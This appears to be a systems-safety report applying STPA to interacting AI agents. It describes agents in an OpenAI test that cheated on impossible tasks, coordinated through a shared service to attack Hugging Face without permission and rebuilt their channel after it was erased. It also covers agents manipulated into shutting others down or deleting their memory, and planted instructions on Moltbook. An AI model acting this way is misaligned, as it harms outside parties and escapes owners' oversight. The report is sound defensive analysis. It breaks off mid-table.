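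Research on other groups of agents is inconclusive. Anderson cites a study by Shen and colleagues in which organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than the underlying model did alone, and another by Papadopoulos and colleagues in which the spread of bad behaviour between agents was easy to limit.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving agents the same impossible tasks and the same means of attack, but letting only a random half read messages from other agents. If both halves misbehaved equally often, contact would have mattered mainly by spreading knowledge. Wijk and colleagues could not test the main model this way because OpenAI had blocked access to it after the incident.

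The answer affects which safeguards matter most. If the board only attracted agents that were already cheating, closing it would make them less effective but would not make them more honest, so OpenAI would also have to change the tasks and the training. If contact itself changes agents, well-behaved agents are at risk wherever they can read messages from badly behaved ones.

### What an analysis beforehand could have found

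1,200 agents form 719,400 pairs, so listing what the agents share is much quicker than checking every pair for links. For each shared service, account, log or website, the analyst can ask whether one agent can change it and whether another can notice the change. Agents could do both with the software service. Wijk and colleagues understand that its maker had not designed it to keep different users' activity separate, so an analyst could have learned this before the test.

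| Part of the analysis | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Loss | An outside company's private data and systems are no longer secure |
| Hazard | Agents in a test can act on systems outside it |
| Unsafe combination | One agent shares a way into an outside system and other agents use it, when none of them has permission |
| Loss scenario | Agents with impossible tasks look for ways to cheat, find each other through the shared service and combine their discoveries. Staff do not see their reasoning |
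| Constraints on the agents | An agent that cannot finish its task by permitted means must stop and report this. It must not take orders from agents outside its task |
| Constraints on the rest of the system | No agent may read what another writes unless the test requires it. Monitors must run on every test. Staff must stop a test when they find unapproved contact |

The diagram would also have made the missing monitors easy to spot, because it would have had no arrow carrying the agents' reasoning to the staff. ExploitGym had estimated that many of its own tasks might be impossible.

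Predicting that agents would use the channel would have been much harder. Anderson notes that Hammond and colleagues had warned in 2025 that groups of agents could develop dangerous abilities or goals that no single member had. An analyst could not have inferred from this warning that agents would turn a software service into a message board, or that some would sacrifice their own results for unfamiliar agents. An analyst who assumed that each agent would pursue only its own score might have expected the agents to ignore each other.

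STPA does not require such a prediction, since a hazard only has to lead to a loss in the worst case. In practice, though, somebody has to decide whether to pay for separate services for tens of thousands of agents, and a channel that no agent has ever used is easy to give low priority. By late May, OpenAI no longer had to guess, because a team had seen the message board. If a written analysis had stated that the agents had no links, that team would have known that one of the test's safety assumptions was false.

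OpenAI has since adopted measures similar to the constraints in the table. It is building more isolated sandboxes and training models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust unauthorised instructions. It also requires monitoring of reasoning in all tests where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

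### What carries over to separately designed agents

OpenAI trained, instructed and owned all the agents in its test. About 95% of those in the attack were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. Copies tend to make similar choices, as they did on Anthropic's server, and here the similarity also helped them cooperate. Agents often understood very terse messages at once, and Wijk and colleagues suggest this was because the agents were the same or similar models doing similar tasks. OpenAI had also trained its models to work together through an approved tool, and believes this habit carried over to the message board.

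The incident is therefore weak evidence that agents from different developers would cooperate in the same way. AISI's tests show that unapproved cooperation is not limited to OpenAI's models, but AISI does not report any cooperation between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

The risk of an unplanned channel does carry over to separately designed agents, because the software service would have stored messages from any developer's agents. Closing such a channel is harder when the agents have different owners. OpenAI could rebuild the service, stop the test and lock away the model. Hugging Face could only protect its own systems. It shut the agents out on 13 July, a week before OpenAI realised the agents were its own.

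## Agents of different owners: Agents of Chaos and Moltbook

OpenAI owned all the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so it could eventually stop them. In two cases from early 2026, agents shared chat servers or a website with people and agents that their owners did not control. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with a small group of agents, sometimes helpfully and sometimes trying to make them misbehave. Moltbook is a public website intended only for AI agents. Both cases involved OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to email, chat, files and a memory that lasts between conversations.

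### Six agents and twenty researchers

The experiment had six named agents. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn ran on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and shared one researcher's server on the chat service Discord. Doug and Mira ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and shared another researcher's server. Each agent had its own virtual machine, could run commands on it without restriction and could edit its own instructions. Each agent's owner set it up and could change its permissions. Everyone else was a non-owner but could still send it messages.

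Shapira and colleagues present 11 case studies, and five more in which their attempts failed. Seven of the 11 involve a single agent dealing with people. In one, Ash gave a non-owner a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that person. In another, a researcher adopted the owner's display name and opened a new private channel, and Ash obeyed an order to delete its own memory and instruction files. Ash had caught the same trick in an existing channel by noticing that the user ID was not the owner's. These failures are serious, but an analysis of one agent and the people who can write to it would cover them.

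The other four cases involved contact between agents. In one, Doug successfully taught Mira how to download research papers, but the other three went badly.

In the most elaborate case, a researcher who was not Ash's owner persuaded it to help write a "constitution" for the chat server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, but the researcher could still edit the text and later added "holidays" with special rules. On one holiday, Ash was supposed to make other agents shut down, and it sent Flux six manipulative emails. Ash also removed people from the server after the researcher put them on a list of banned members. It refused about half of the time, but gave in once the researcher reworded the instructions. Ash also sent the link to Jarvis, without any instruction to do so from the researcher or in the document. There is no report that Flux shut down or that Jarvis adopted the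 rules.

In the second case, a non-owner told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages and always add a follow-up question. The agents continued for about an hour and designed a coordination protocol before stopping on their own. Each reply was harmless, but together the replies used up computing resources for a purpose the owner had not chosen.

In the third, which took place after the two weeks, a researcher posed as Ash's owner, made up an emergency involving a named person and asked Ash to spread the warning. Ash emailed its entire contact list. It also tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, but its account there happened to be suspended.

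Contact between agents sometimes helped. A researcher asked Doug and Mira separately to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. When they later read each other's summaries, Doug warned Mira that the requests followed a pattern, and Mira said it would stop complying. However, Shapira and colleagues found no lasting record of this decision in Mira's memory files, so Mira might have complied again later.

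Agreement between agents can also be weaker evidence than it seems. A researcher emailed the agents Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner and warning that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. Both correctly rejected the email, and each treated the other's judgment as support for its own. But both had checked the claim by messaging the Discord account the email warned about, and an impostor would also have replied that everything was fine.

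The experiment provides limited evidence about agents with different owners. Ash and Flux had the same owner and model, as did Doug and Mira. Most of the conflicts were between an owner and other people who could write to the owner's agent. In a later web version, Shapira and colleagues add that their set-up did not follow OpenClaw's security recommendations, which advise against giving untrusted people direct access to an agent's chat channels. They were also looking for weaknesses and did not try to estimate how often such failures occur.

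### Planted instructions on Moltbook

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026. It works like the discussion site Reddit, with boards, posts, comments and votes. An OpenClaw agent typically visits every few hours, reads some posts and decides whether to respond. Reading posts exposes it to prompt injection, an attack in which someone writes text so that a language model treats it as an instruction.

*Risk Assessment Report: Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (2026), from the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, contains the first count of such attacks. Riegler and Gautam collected 19,802 posts from the site's first 72 hours and found planted instructions in 506 of them, or 2.6%. An account called thehackerman wrote 60 of these posts, telling "AI agents reading this" to upvote the post and follow an account called Hackerclaw.

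Other posts could have done more damage. In *When Agents Talk*, the security company 10a Labs (2026) classified 228,684 posts from the first seventeen days and judged 3,378 of them (1.48%) malicious. One invited agents to join a "hospital" by running a single command, which would have downloaded a stranger's program and run it on the owner's machine. Another offered free access to a Claude model through a server whose operator could have read everything the agents sent. The two studies used different definitions, so the lower percentage does not show that attacks became rarer.

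Neither study measured how many agents obeyed. Riegler and Gautam call the manipulation techniques effective, but a count of attempts cannot show that. In the experiment by Shapira and colleagues, Ash eventually followed the edited constitution, but an agent refused to broadcast a disguised message that would have told other agents to send their identifiers to an outsider.

Moltbook also had a security flaw that let outsiders alter posts. The founder had AI write all of the site's code. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, explains that the code sent to every visitor's browser contained a database key, and the database had no rules limiting what the key's holder could do. Anyone who found the key could read private messages and take over any of 1.5 million registered agents. Wiz reported the flaw on 31 January. The site's first repair protected the agents' login tokens, but Wiz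 could still edit posts and changed one to prove it. The site fixed this about 75 minutes after the first repair.

While the flaw was open, an attacker could have put a command into a popular post by a well-known agent. A reader that checked the author's name would have found nothing wrong. Wiz does not report that anyone else did this.

### How much of the activity came from people

Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners behind the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 agents each. Moltbook did not stop people from registering agents in bulk or posting as an agent themselves. A researcher at Tenable, another security company, posed as an agent and found mostly spam and scams (*I pretended to be an AI agent on Moltbook*).

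Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate people from agents by the timing of their posts. An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at regular intervals, while one that a person prompts by hand should post irregularly. Li divided the standard deviation of each account's intervals by their mean. An account that posts exactly every four hours scores 0, and one with intervals of one, one and ten hours scores more than 1. Li counted accounts that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and those that scored above 1 as influenced by people. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were influenced by people, and the rest were unclear.

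These percentages are rough, because a person can run a script on a schedule and an unreliable computer can make an agent's timing irregular. Li's main check was a 44-hour shutdown in early February, after which every agent had to log in again. Irregular accounts made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours after the restart, compared with 36.9% overall. Li attributes this to people reconnecting their agents by hand. But Li also found that the share of autonomous accounts was much higher in the days after the restart than before the shutdown, and contradicts the first explanation by saying that these agents resumed first because they didn't need reconnecting.

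The evidence of bot farming is stronger. Four accounts wrote almost a third of the comments that Li analysed, nearly all on 5 February. When two or more of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. 10a Labs also found two spam campaigns on 31 January, with 7,179 posts in total and a peak of 4,999 in one minute. One operator probably ran both accounts behind the campaigns, Hackerclaw and thehackerman. The second campaign included the planted commands that Riegler and Gautam had noticed.

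Moltbook is therefore poor evidence of how agents behave without human direction. News reports had highlighted agents that founded a religion or called for the end of humanity. Li traced six of these widely shared themes to their first appearance and found that none started with a clearly autonomous account. In Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, Riegler says that the most prolific manipulators had been instructed to behave that way. The same doubt applies to studies of how accounts influence each other. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 accounts for a month and found that early hostile replies led to more conflict later in a thread, but some of those accounts may have been people or simple scripts.

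This objection applies less to the count of planted instructions, because a command in a post is equally dangerous to the agent that reads it whether a person, a script or another agent wrote it. The objection does affect what the likely cause is. The attackers whom researchers have identified on Moltbook seem to have been people exploiting agents, so training agents to be less hostile to each other would have done little to stop them.

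### What has happened to the site since

In early February 2026, Moltbook began requiring accounts to solve a puzzle before posting. 10a Labs notes that a person can solve it by hand or with a language model, so the puzzle does not prove that an agent wrote the post.

The site has kept growing. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026, revised in October) analyses over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. This is far more activity than the early studies covered, but the number of active agents is only about an eighth of the 1.5 million agents that the site claimed in its first week. Moltbook also seems to have a new owner, Meta, the parent company of Facebook. A rival site that launched in October presented itself as an improvement on "Moltbook (Meta)", according to ClawBeat's *dont Show HN:made a better Moltbook(Meta) alt.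 for agents* (2026).

### Commands that arrive as information

An owner who drew a control structure for Ash would treat messages from non-owners as information, like the customers' emails in the refund example. But a language model receives its owner's instructions, a stranger's email and a web page as one stream of text. Shapira and colleagues argue that the model cannot reliably tell instructions from information, and that better engineering around it will not completely fix this.

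An analyst therefore has to draw a possible command arrow from everyone who can write text that the agent reads. For Ash, that includes anyone who can edit a document its memory links to. For an agent on Moltbook, it includes every account on the site, and while the flaw was open it also included anyone with the database key.

| Part of the analysis | The edited constitution | A planted command on Moltbook |
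| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss | People lose access to a server they are entitled to use | A stranger obtains an owner's passwords |
| Hazard | Someone without authority over an agent can direct what it does | Someone without authority over an agent can direct what it does |
| Unsafe control action | Ash removes members when the owner has not decided to ban them | An agent runs a command from a post when its owner has not approved it |
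| Unsafe combination | Ash passes on the link and another agent adopts the rules, when an outsider can change them | One agent obeys the command and reposts it, and other agents obey the repost |
| Loss scenario | Ash treats the document as rules it has agreed to. The outsider changes them after Ash has saved the link | The agent treats the post as advice from another agent. The author is a person collecting passwords |
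| Constraint on the agent | It must take standing rules only from its owner | It must not run commands that it finds in posts |
| Constraints on the rest of the system | Software must hold every removal until the owner confirms it. The agent's memory must not link to documents that others can edit | The agent must not have access to passwords while it reads public posts. The site must block posts that contain commands |

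The constraints on the agents depend on the agents recognising who has authority. On Discord, an owner can help by writing their permanent user ID into the agent's instructions, since anyone can copy a display name. Shapira and colleagues point out that this is harder when an agent works across many services with no common ID. On Moltbook, even a genuine ID would have proved little while outsiders could read the login tokens. The constraints on the rest of the system are safer because they limit what an agent can do after reading a stranger's text, even if the text has fooled it.

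### When nobody can impose a rule on everyone

Each owner on Moltbook controls only their own agents. OpenClaw's developers choose its default settings, but owners can change them, and the companies that train the models do not run the site. The site can affect the most agents, because every post passes through it. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that hard constraints changed agents' behaviour on Moltbook overnight, while agents largely ignored softer guidance. But the site controls only its own servers, so if a post has already led an agent to install a stranger's program on its owner's computer, deleting the post does not remove the program.

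Fortunately, some protection works even if only part of the population adopts it. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, warns in *Lessons from Moltbook* that one planted instruction could spread through a whole network of agents, because each agent's output becomes another's input. Suppose each agent that obeys an instruction also reposts it, r agents read each repost, and a fraction p of those readers obey. Each agent that obeys then leads to R new ones:

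R = r × p

If 100 agents read each repost and 2% obey, R is 2. The number of newly affected agents then doubles every round, so one agent leads to 1,024 new ones in the tenth round. If only 0.5% obey, R is 0.5 and the chain soon dies out. If R starts at 2 and a share s of agents has software that blocks such instructions, R falls to 2 × (1 − s), so the chain shrinks once more than half of the agents are protected. The site can also lower r by limiting how often an account posts.

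A priority rule for pilots, by contrast, fails if one of two crews does not follow it. Stopping the chain still leaves the other half of the agents exposed to the original post. Hackerclaw's operator also did not need a chain, since one script could post thousands of copies. Simula and 10a Labs counted planted posts but measured neither r nor p, so we cannot tell from their figures whether an instruction would have spread on its own.

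### How common these interactions are

In mid-2026, most companies had little that resembled Moltbook. Reid and colleagues describe deliberate coordination between agents as "rare". The main exception they found was in software development, where a coding agent often starts helper agents to work on parts of a task. Some customer-service systems also pass a request from one agent to a specialist agent. Usually only one agent is active at a time and the second receives all the information the first one had, so there are few opportunities for misunderstandings.

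This finding comes from conversations with selected companies, including online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups. Reid and colleagues thank ten people for advice on industry practice but give no figures for how many companies connect their agents. They call their account a snapshot of a fast-moving field. It is good evidence that such systems were unusual among the companies they consulted, but it provides little evidence about other countries or about industry practice several months later.

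Their finding is compatible with Moltbook's 185,000 active agents, because private individuals run many of the agents that interact in public. Someone who installs OpenClaw at home does not need approval from a legal or security department. Reid and colleagues report that such agents have started to use companies' customer services, so a company may deal with strangers' agents before it has connected any of its own.

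## What the cases have in common, and an STPA adapted to them

The table compares the eight cases. "Training and instructions" means courses and manuals for pilots and soldiers, and design and settings for simple programs.

| Case | What was separate | Link between the controllers | False belief | Who could have imposed a constraint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Überlingen collision | Training, instructions, owners | Airspace, radio, the link between the TCAS units | The Zurich controller expected the Boeing to stay level | ICAO |
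| Tornado shootdown | Training, instructions, owners | Airspace, IFF signals | The Tornado's crew thought they were identifying themselves. The battery's crew thought they saw a missile | The headquarters in Qatar |
| Flash crash | Design, settings, owners | Prices and trading volume | The seller's program treated resales as demand | The exchange and the regulators |
| Pricing programs | Settings, owners, sometimes design | Public prices | The booksellers' programs treated a rival's price as a guide to the book's value. The programs that kept prices high had no false belief | Either bookseller. For high prices, competition authorities |
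| Driving models | Training | The road | Each model expected the other car to move to the same side | The road authority |
| Coding agents | Instructions | One server | Each agent thought the others were sabotaging its work | The program's owner |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Only the tasks | A service for installing software | OpenAI thought the agents had no links. Some agents treated other agents' orders as permission | OpenAI |
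| *Agents of Chaos* and Moltbook | On Moltbook, owners and instructions, and possibly training | Posts, emails, shared documents | Some agents treated strangers' text as instructions | The site, in part. Nobody could bind every agent |

In nearly every case, someone acted on a false belief about another controller. The action usually made sense given that belief, so testing one controller alone would have found nothing wrong. In several cases, the effect then spread through something the designers had not considered a link, such as trading volume or a software installation service.

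Some cases fit this pattern only partly. The programs that kept prices high correctly predicted that their rivals would match a price cut. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they lacked permission, so a more accurate picture of the other agents would not have stopped them. The Tornado probably had a broken part. An adapted method therefore still needs STPA's ordinary search for causes inside each controller.

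The table also shows that agents that are separate in only one respect can still cause this kind of harm. The driving models differed only in training, and the coding agents only in instructions. OpenAI's agents were mostly copies of one model with one owner. An analyst who skipped the method because all the agents came from the same developer would have missed both the fight over the server and the attack on Hugging Face.

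In seven of the eight cases, somebody had enough authority to impose the missing constraint, and in several of those cases they did so afterwards. This probably makes the problem look easier than it is, because well-documented accidents tend to come from fields such as aviation and finance, where an authority investigates what went wrong and can then change the rules. Two AI agents whose owners have never heard of each other may have no such authority above them.

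### Written rules, learned behaviour and adaptation

The airlines at Überlingen and the company that sold the E-minis had written rules that an analyst could have read in advance. No such document exists for learned behaviour. An analyst can read a language model's instructions, but they do not determine what it will do. In the pricing experiments, for instance, a sentence about avoiding price wars was enough to raise prices. For agents like these, the analyst has to replace a single predicted behaviour with a range, and then test the agent to find where in that range it falls.

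Agents also differ in whether they adjust to each other. The booksellers' programs applied the same two multipliers every day, so simple arithmetic gives the price on any date. Agents that adapt are harder to predict, and they also respond to safeguards. For example, after OpenAI erased its agents' message board, the agents quickly replaced it. An analyst who proposes a constraint for such agents has to consider how they will respond to it.

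Adaptation can also repair a failure. Most of the Mythos 5 agents on Anthropic's server eventually made peace, whereas the booksellers' programs would have kept raising the price until a person stepped in. The analyst therefore has to consider both the harm that adaptation could cause and how long it would take to repair a failure.

### What published methods already cover

Published work already contains much of an adapted method, but in separate pieces. In *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) used STPA to list ways people could lose control of an AI system. They say their work does not yet fully address some kinds of system, including those with several AI agents and those with no single controller.

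For example, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) includes a table of unsafe control actions for a software engineer who can send commands to a model or shut it down. In one entry, the engineer shuts the model down too late, after it has refused several commands. If two engineers share the model, each may wait because they expect the other to act. A table for one engineer leaves this problem out, and to find it the analyst has to look at both engineers' actions together.

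Kopeikin's unsafe combinations do that. Placke had earlier developed a way to find conflicts between control systems that different teams may have built without coordinating, and tried it on three driver-assistance systems. It found conflicts that would have kept them from working together. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) extends STPA to systems that change themselves while running. It looks for causes of hazards in both the part that makes the changes and the part being changed.

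The next table separates these published methods from proposed additions based on the eight cases. The combined method has not been tested on working agents.

| Step | Published method | Addition from the cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Losses | List everyone with a stake in the system | Ask separately about people who do not own, use or instruct any of the agents |
| 2. Control structure | Draw the controllers, their actions, their feedback and the links between them | Draw the shared environment, possible unplanned channels, and unknown controllers with a range of behaviour |
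| 3. Unsafe control actions | Kopeikin's unsafe combinations and Placke's conflicts | Ask what happens if many agents do the same thing at once |
| 4. Loss scenarios | Kopeikin's nine dynamics, Johnson's nine elements of coordination, and adaptation within one system | Look for unwritten conventions and for agents that adapt to each other |
| 5. Constraints | Reid and colleagues' sorting of controls by who can act | Check that this party can detect a breach, can stop it and has a reason to |
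| 6. Assumptions | Warning signs based on assumptions, and joint tests | Give every assumption about another agent a test or a signal, and name who must respond |

### Step 1: losses to outsiders

The analyst starts as in ordinary STPA, then asks who could be harmed even though they don't own, use or instruct any of the agents. This question comes from the case of the pricing programs, where an analysis based only on the sellers' losses would miss the harm to customers. Hugging Face was also an outsider, since it had no part in OpenAI's test.

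Preventing one person's loss may cause another's, as when a price cut helps customers but costs sellers money. The analyst should write down both losses and have someone with the authority to choose between them decide. Otherwise the agents may choose, as they did in the contest over the programming language.

In this step, the analyst also draws the system's boundary differently, around everything that the interacting agents can affect together, and works out who controls which part in Step 5. Leveson and Thomas advise including only what the designers have some control over, which would leave out the bank's agent in the refund example and so miss the double refund. The drawback of the wider boundary is a longer list of hazards, including some that the analyst's own organisation can do little about.

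### Step 2: the shared environment and unknown controllers

In the control structure, the analyst draws whatever the agents share, such as the market in the flash crash, as a process that all of them control. If one agent can change this shared process and another can notice the change, as with the software service that OpenAI's agents used, the analyst also draws a possible channel between the two agents, even if nobody intends to use it.

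Reid and colleagues describe a case in which a file's name was enough to create such a channel. In mid-2025, agents from several developers were organising an event in AI Village, a public experiment in which agents share a group chat and files. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Claude Sonnet created an empty file whose name suggested an export of it. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it was not real. Everyone knew that the agents shared files, but nobody had planned for a file's name to count as evidence.

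Some controllers will be unknown, such as a customer's agent that a shop has never dealt with. The analyst still draws a box for each one, but writes a range of behaviour in it instead of a single rule. Kopeikin and colleagues' description of controllers gives a starting list, including whether the other controller's role is fixed in advance, changes during the work or is improvised. The cases show that the other controller may also follow a different convention, never reply, be a copy of one's own agent or change its behaviour in response.

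The governance tier determines how wide the range should be. If one organisation runs all the agents, it can look up their instructions and test the agents. Under agreed rules, the range covers everything the rules allow, plus honest misunderstandings of them. In an open environment, Reid and colleagues advise assuming that any unknown agent may be hostile, however cooperative it seems at first.

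Agents can also add links after the analyst finishes the diagram. Reid and colleagues cite a demonstration by Zenity Labs, a security company, in which planted text made an OpenClaw agent connect to a chat controlled by an attacker. The analyst should therefore list the tools an agent could use to open a new channel and treat each one as a possible link.

### Step 3: unsafe combinations and crowds

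Here the analyst looks for unsafe control actions by each controller and then for unsafe combinations, including the gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in authority that Kopeikin describes. Placke's approach may suit companies that do not want to show each other their designs, because it starts from the early results of an STPA. Each company could analyse its own agent and share only a list of the control actions and when each is unsafe.

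The adapted STPA also looks for hazards caused by many agents acting, or failing to act, at the same time. For each control action, the analyst asks what would happen if every agent took it at once, what would happen if none did, and how many agents it would take to cause a hazard. These questions come partly from the market makers that all stopped trading in the flash crash and the Claude agents that flooded a job queue.

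Reid and colleagues give an example that has not happened yet. Many people have agents that shop for insurance or energy. When one company cuts its price slightly, all the agents switch to it. The company raises its price because of the sudden demand, so the agents all leave for the next cheapest company, which then raises its price too. Each agent gets its owner a good deal, but together they keep moving customers from one company to another.

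Suppose 200,000 customers have such agents, and an energy company can process 5,000 new contracts a day. The company reaches its limit if 2.5% of the agents choose it on the same day. Since all the agents see the same price cut, this is much more likely to happen than it would be with people who compare prices once a year.

Asking about crowds also saves work, because three questions about each of two actions make six, however many controllers there are. An analyst who asks only these six will miss hazards that arise when particular agents do different things, as at Überlingen, so the search for unsafe combinations is still necessary.

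### Step 4: causes that lie between agents

For each unsafe action or combination of actions, the analyst first looks for causes inside each controller, then for causes that depend on how the controllers observe and affect each other.

| Cause | What the analyst asks | Case behind it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong model of another agent | What does each agent expect the other to do, and what would correct a wrong expectation? | The Tornado shootdown and the fight over the server |
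| Different conventions | Which messages or moves are safe only if both agents interpret them in the same way? | The driving models |
| Adaptation | What will each agent learn from the other's responses, and where will that lead after many rounds? | The language models that kept prices high |
| Disputed authority | Whose order does each agent follow when two orders conflict, and does everyone agree? | Überlingen and the "GO" order on the message board |

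The work on self-adaptive systems already treats adaptation as a cause of hazards. When two agents adapt to each other, however, each change by one gives the other a reason to change, so the analyst has to follow the exchange over several rounds, as with the feedback loop in the flash crash.

Authority can also change during an interaction. In another of Reid and colleagues' examples, a company lets its agent spend up to $20,000 on servers, and negotiations take several days. Meanwhile, the company lowers the limit to $10,000, the amount it had originally intended. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it signs a deal above the new limit. The seller has done nothing wrong and may already have shipped the servers.

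### Step 5: a constraint for whoever can enforce it

When agents have separate owners, a constraint is of little use until someone who can enforce it has accepted it. Reid and colleagues sort controls by who can enforce them. When several organisations work under agreed rules, each organisation governs its own agents, their agreement binds the organisations, and the shared infrastructure limits what can pass between the agents.

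The cases suggest some checks on each choice of owner:

- **Can the owner detect a breach?** The exchange could see every order in the flash crash, but no single trader could see who was reselling to whom.
- **Can the owner stop it?** The CME could pause the E-mini without any trader's cooperation. Hugging Face could only shut the agents out of its own systems.
- **Does the owner have a reason to?** Sellers profit from high prices, so a rule against tacit collusion needs an outside enforcer.
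- **Does the constraint work if only some parties adopt it?** A filter for planted instructions protects the agents that have it. A rule about whom to obey in the air can fail if one of two crews ignores it.

If nobody passes these checks, the analyst should record the constraint as unenforced and write a weaker one for the analyst's own side. The shop that cannot stop the bank from reversing a charge can still ask the bank before paying. The stronger constraint should stay on the list so that regulators and industry bodies can see what is missing.

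### Step 6: a test or a signal for each assumption

By this point, the analysis contains many assumptions about other agents. A presentation published by the Flight Safety Foundation (2018) attributes accidents to assumptions that were wrong from the start or became wrong over time. Leveson's *A systems approach to risk management through leading safety indicators* (2015) describes how to find warning signs for a particular system, rather than general ones such as a maintenance backlog. The analyst lists the assumptions that safety depends on and looks for signs that each one no longer holds. Leveson and Thomas have a chapter on this in their handbook.

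For separately designed agents, a joint test can show whether an assumption is true now, and a monitored signal can show when it stops being true. Both are necessary because another company can replace its agent's model overnight. Each assumption also needs a named person to respond to the signal. If there had been one, the OpenAI team that saw agents using a message board in May 2026 would have known whom to tell.

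A joint test also needs a comparison test in which the interaction is removed or changed. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) warn in *SoK*, a review of 197 works on multi-agent security, that researchers can easily mistake a failure in a group of agents for one caused by their interaction. The driving experiment, for example, had no comparison pair of models trained on the same rules.

When the other company will not take part, Reid and colleagues suggest testing against a variety of simulated partners, which can be copies of one's own agent. They consider this less valid than a joint test. Testing against copies will also fail to reveal clashes between the two companies' conventions.

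### A worked example: 18 of what, and when?

Reid and colleagues illustrate a misunderstanding between a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent with an order that has three fields: coffee, 03-07-2026 and 18. The buyer's agent means 18 bags for 7 March, but the supplier's agent reads it as 18 crates for 3 July. The order is complete and correctly formatted, so neither agent has a reason to ask. In another of their examples, a travel-booking agent notices that the departure airport field is empty and asks for the information. A fixed format helps agents notice missing information like this, but not that they interpret the same entry differently.

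The example is invented, but Reid and colleagues report that Walmart already uses agents from a company called Pactum to negotiate with suppliers, whose side is still human. Reid and colleagues had also already identified the misunderstanding, so the example can show how the six steps fit together but not whether the method would have found the problem.

Suppose the buyer is a café and the supplier is a roaster. They trade through an online marketplace whose rules both have accepted. Their agents have different developers, instructions and owners. A bag holds one kilogram and costs $20, and a crate holds ten bags. The café expects 18 bags, or 18 kilograms, for $360, while the roaster plans to send 18 crates, or 180 kilograms, for $3,600.

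#### Losses and hazards

- L-1: the café has no coffee to sell.
- L-2: the café or the roaster pays for coffee that nobody wanted.
- L-3: another customer goes without coffee because the roaster has set it aside for this order.

The last of these is the loss to an outsider. The other customer has no part in the order and may never learn why the roaster turned them away.

- H-1: the café's coffee will run out before the next delivery [L-1].
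- H-2: the roaster has set aside or shipped coffee that no customer wants [L-2, L-3].

Neither hazard mentions dates or crates, because the misunderstanding is only one possible cause.

#### Control structure

| Controller | Control actions | Feedback | What it takes for granted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Café's manager | Sets the budget, can cancel orders | A weekly summary from the buyer agent | Coffee listed as ordered will arrive |
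| Buyer agent | Places and cancels orders | The café's stock, replies from the supplier agent | The supplier agent puts the month first and counts in bags |
| Supplier agent | Accepts orders, sets coffee aside, tells the warehouse to ship | Orders, the roaster's stock | The buyer agent puts the day first and counts in crates |
| Roaster's manager | Sets sales rules, can stop a shipment | A monthly sales report | The supplier agent accepts only orders that customers want |
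| Marketplace | Passes on or rejects orders, holds payments | The contents of each order | A correctly filled field means the same thing to both sides |

The agents share the order record, the payment system and the roaster's stock. The marketplace shows every buyer how much coffee the roaster has left, and this display could serve as an unplanned channel. When the supplier agent sets aside 180 kilograms, the displayed stock falls, and other cafés' agents can see the change.

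The supplier agent is an unknown controller to the café. Even if the analyst assumes the agent is honest and considers only two readings of the date and two units, just one of the four combinations gives the café what it wants.

| | Supplier agent counts in bags | Supplier agent counts in crates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supplier agent puts the month first | 18 kilograms on 7 March, as intended | 180 kilograms on 7 March |
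| Supplier agent puts the day first | Nothing until July, then 18 kilograms | Nothing until July, then 180 kilograms |

#### Unsafe combinations

| Problem | Buyer agent | Supplier agent | Context | Hazard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gap | Buys no coffee elsewhere | Ships nothing before July | The café needs coffee by 7 March | H-1 |
| Overlap | Buys from a second roaster and leaves the first order open | Ships the first order | The café needs only one delivery | H-2 |
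| Transfer | Leaves the decision to cancel to the café's manager | Ships before the manager decides | The café no longer wants the coffee | H-2 |
| Mismatch | Cancels the order | Treats an accepted order as final and ships | Each side believes that the decision is its own | H-2 |
| Crowd | Orders extra coffee, as many other cafés' agents do | Accepts every order | The marketplace shows that stock is low | H-2 |

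Most of these actions would pass a review that covered only one agent. Shipping on 3 July is correct if the order says 3 July, and not buying coffee elsewhere is sensible if coffee is on its way.

#### Two loss scenarios

In the first scenario, the two agents use different conventions for reading dates. The marketplace's software checks only that every field has a valid entry, and both readings of the date are valid. The supplier agent replies "accepted", which the buyer agent takes as confirmation of 18 bags for 7 March. Nothing arrives that day, and the café has no coffee for two days, until a second roaster delivers.

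The buyer agent then cancels the first order, and the supplier agent answers "noted". The buyer agent takes this to mean the order is cancelled, but the supplier agent's instructions treat accepted orders as final. In June, the roaster turns away another customer because it has set aside 180 kilograms for the café. The coffee arrives on 3 July, 118 days after the café wanted it, and the two companies argue about who should pay. All three losses have occurred, although both agents followed their instructions.

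In the second scenario, the agents understand the format perfectly and have traded for months. The buyer agent asks for coffee two days before the café needs it, to be safe. The supplier agent learns that this customer does not complain when a delivery is two days late, so it starts to ship that late. The buyer agent notices the delay and asks for the next delivery four days early. The supplier agent learns that it can be four days late, and so on.

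| Order | Buyer agent asks for delivery | Supplier agent delivers after the date on the order | Coffee arrives |
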